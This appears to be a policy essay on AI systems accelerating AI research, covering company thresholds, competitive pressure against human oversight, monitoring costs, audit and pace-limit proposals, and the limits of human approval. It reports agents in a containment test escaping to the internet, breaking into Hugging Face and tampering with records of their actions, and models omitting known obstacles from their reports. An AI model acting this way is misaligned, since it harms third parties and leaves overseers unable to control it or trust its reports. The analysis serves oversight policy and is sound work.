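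The clearest example of lost control so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident is evidence about containing agents rather than about faults passing from one generation of models to the next, because the agents weren't developing a new model.

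Faster progress would also leave less time to respond. At ten times today's pace, AI would make five years' worth of progress in the six months a government might take to write a rule. Chan and colleagues think the problem would be worst where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. Chan and colleagues also warn that a company or state with a large lead could escape the checks that others place on its power.

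They acknowledge that these effects are uncertain. AI might surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it surpasses them in general, which would give society more time. It could also speed up safety research. Keeping people involved would not remove all these dangers, since a company whose staff choose every experiment can still progress too fast for governments to keep up.

### Pressures to remove people

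The faster AI gets, the more speed a company gives up by keeping people in the process. When AI is ten times as fast as people, a company that leaves them 5% of the work loses about a third of the speed it could have had. When AI is 100 times as fast, the company loses five sixths. A company could therefore make a sensible decision to keep people in charge and find a few years later that the decision slows it down much more.

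Researchers already value AI agents highly compared with human colleagues. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical and covered only three months, so the answers don't show that OpenAI could permanently do without those people.

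Supervision uses computing power as well as time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% overhead. A company that uses this much computing power for monitoring has less left for experiments than a rival that doesn't.

Suppose Tarn and a rival both want to review their models' work carefully, but neither wants to be the only one that does. Unless each can verify that the other is doing so, both may cut back. OpenAI describes a similar problem in InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company says it suspended training of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards.

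Governments have the same problem with higher stakes. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals might threaten or attack it first to prevent this. Even without rivals, delay has a downside, because faster research could bring medical treatments years earlier.

Companies sometimes accept delays. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says was unrelated to any safety incident. A six-week delay is much easier to accept than a permanent limit on speed, so these cases are weak evidence that companies would keep people in charge if a rival were pulling ahead.

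### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have both defined levels of AI-driven research that call for extra caution, but the two companies measure different things. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, which its Responsible Scaling Policy describes as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Iron Makes Iron* quotes a warning to investors in which Anthropic used the same wording and said it might soon reach this threshold.

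Whether Anthropic has already crossed this threshold depends partly on how you read "attributable to AI". If AI has to produce the whole doubling, and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimates, then progress must reach 2.25 times the old pace. That is above METR's central estimate but within its range of uncertainty.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead sets levels for what a model can do. The 2025 version rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. A High rating requires strong security controls, and a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development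 until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so later ratings may use different definitions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rated no model in that family High for self-improvement. Four months later, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and the related GPT-6.2 Sol below High. The card describes Astra as the first model at this level that OpenAI has deployed externally, so an unreleased model may have reached it earlier. OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring and strengthened the containment of models during internal training and testing. It has not announced a halt, which the framework requires only at Critical.

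OpenAI used five tests to assess self-improvement. The model had to:

- find out why failed research experiments had gone wrong;
- write faster code for an OpenAI chip;
- cut the time needed to train a small language model;
- improve an already trained model within a fixed budget;
- train models on data from machine-learning competitions.

All five tests set the goal in advance, so a model could do well on them and still have the weak research taste seen in the shadow evaluations. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model internally, but not on their own.

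A model can be rated High even if OpenAI's progress hasn't doubled. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the ECI, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. A model could therefore pass OpenAI's threshold while the company's pace stays far below Anthropic's threshold. Neither threshold specifies how much of the research people must do.

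### Reporting, auditors and limits on pace

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an acceleration starts, because normal policymaking would be too slow once it was underway. Unusually, their co-authors include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who help run companies these policies would restrict.

The first proposal is that companies report to governments and outside auditors in a standard form. The reports would cover how much AI contributes to research, how fast algorithms are improving, and which shortages are slowing progress. Companies would also disclose how they decide to use a new model more widely in their own research, how they supervise it, and any incidents. The rules would apply mainly to companies whose AI is among the best at AI research or passes a fixed level of ability.

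Auditors could also work inside the companies, or evaluate new systems before the companies use them internally. Chan and colleagues compare this with the supervision of American nuclear plants and banks. An auditor on site could learn about a model months before its release, when the company may already be using it to build its successor. But an auditor who can only observe can't stop anything, so Chan and colleagues also discuss ways to constrain the research.

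Governments could limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, require safety measures before a company continues, and set procedures for pausing particular research in a data centre. They could also require companies to run some systems on networks with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues recognise that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. They also want countries to share incident reports and develop ways to verify any agreement to limit the pace.

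A limit on AI capabilities needs a good measure of them. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argue that even an AI that shares human aims could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. InfoCom reports that they want to base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay under the limit while its models became much better at research.

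Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two depend on agreement from rivals and governments, which no company can bring about alone.

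President Donald Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and Axios reported that he considered a strong, smart president the only guardrail AI needed. But a president can't respond to automation that a company keeps secret.

Ball makes a more detailed case against broad restrictions in *Iron Makes Iron*. He wants laws that keep people in control of AI development, but fears that alarm about self-improvement will lead governments to treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. They might then block progress in medicine and ignore the harm to economic growth and national security. His employer, OpenAI, has an interest in the outcome, though he says the views are his own. His distinction between weak and strong recursion helps in judging particular rules. A rule that requires a person to choose the research goals restricts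 only full automation, while a limit on the pace of research also restricts companies where people still make all the important decisions.

### Whether approval is enough

A company could keep people in the process while leaving them little to do. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Its researchers also say people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another believed he was still the better judge of ideas but was "not at all sure" this would last.

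These people do much more than approve results. If AI took over the choice of ideas, they could still reject its proposals, but they would see only the ones it picked. Suppose Tarn's AI considers 200 experiments a week and recommends three, and a researcher rejects one. The AI has already eliminated 197 that she never saw. Her veto could keep the research away from dangerous projects, but it would give her little influence over what the research discovered.

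She would also have less and less time for each decision. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI was using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday in its research organisation, and the later Russian report gives 5.7 per researcher. At 5.7, a researcher who spends two hours a day on review has about two and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. She doesn't need to check all of it, since agents spend some of it watching training runs, but she has to rely on their summaries to decide what to check. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

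Approval works better when there are few decisions and the reviewer can test each one independently. In a November 2026 preprint, described in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers let an open model edit its own weights. Eight sessions produced only three edits for submission, and the best raised the model's accuracy on unseen mathematical problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way. A person could examine three edits carefully. But a better mathematics score doesn't show whether the edit also made the model less honest, so the reviewer would need her own tests.

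To guide research rather than just approve it, people would need to be able to propose experiments, see the options the AI rejected and rerun important results without its help. They would also need the authority to stop work that looks successful, even when a rival is moving faster.
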